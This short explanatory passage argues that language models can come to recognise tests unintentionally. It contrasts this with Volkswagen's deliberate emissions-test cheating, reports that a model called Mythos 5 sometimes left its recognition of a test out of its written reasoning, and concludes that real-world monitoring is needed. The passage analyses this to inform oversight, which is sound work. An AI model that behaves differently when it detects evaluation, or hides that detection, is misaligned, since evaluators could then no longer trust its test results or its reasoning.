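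Language models also differ in kind from ordinary software because they can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but engineers had added that function on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 did not always mention in its written reasoning that it had recognised a test. More tests of the same kind cannot correct the resulting error, because the model may recognise those as well. Developers also need evidence from real use, such as the monitoring that revealed Opus 5's rare failures.
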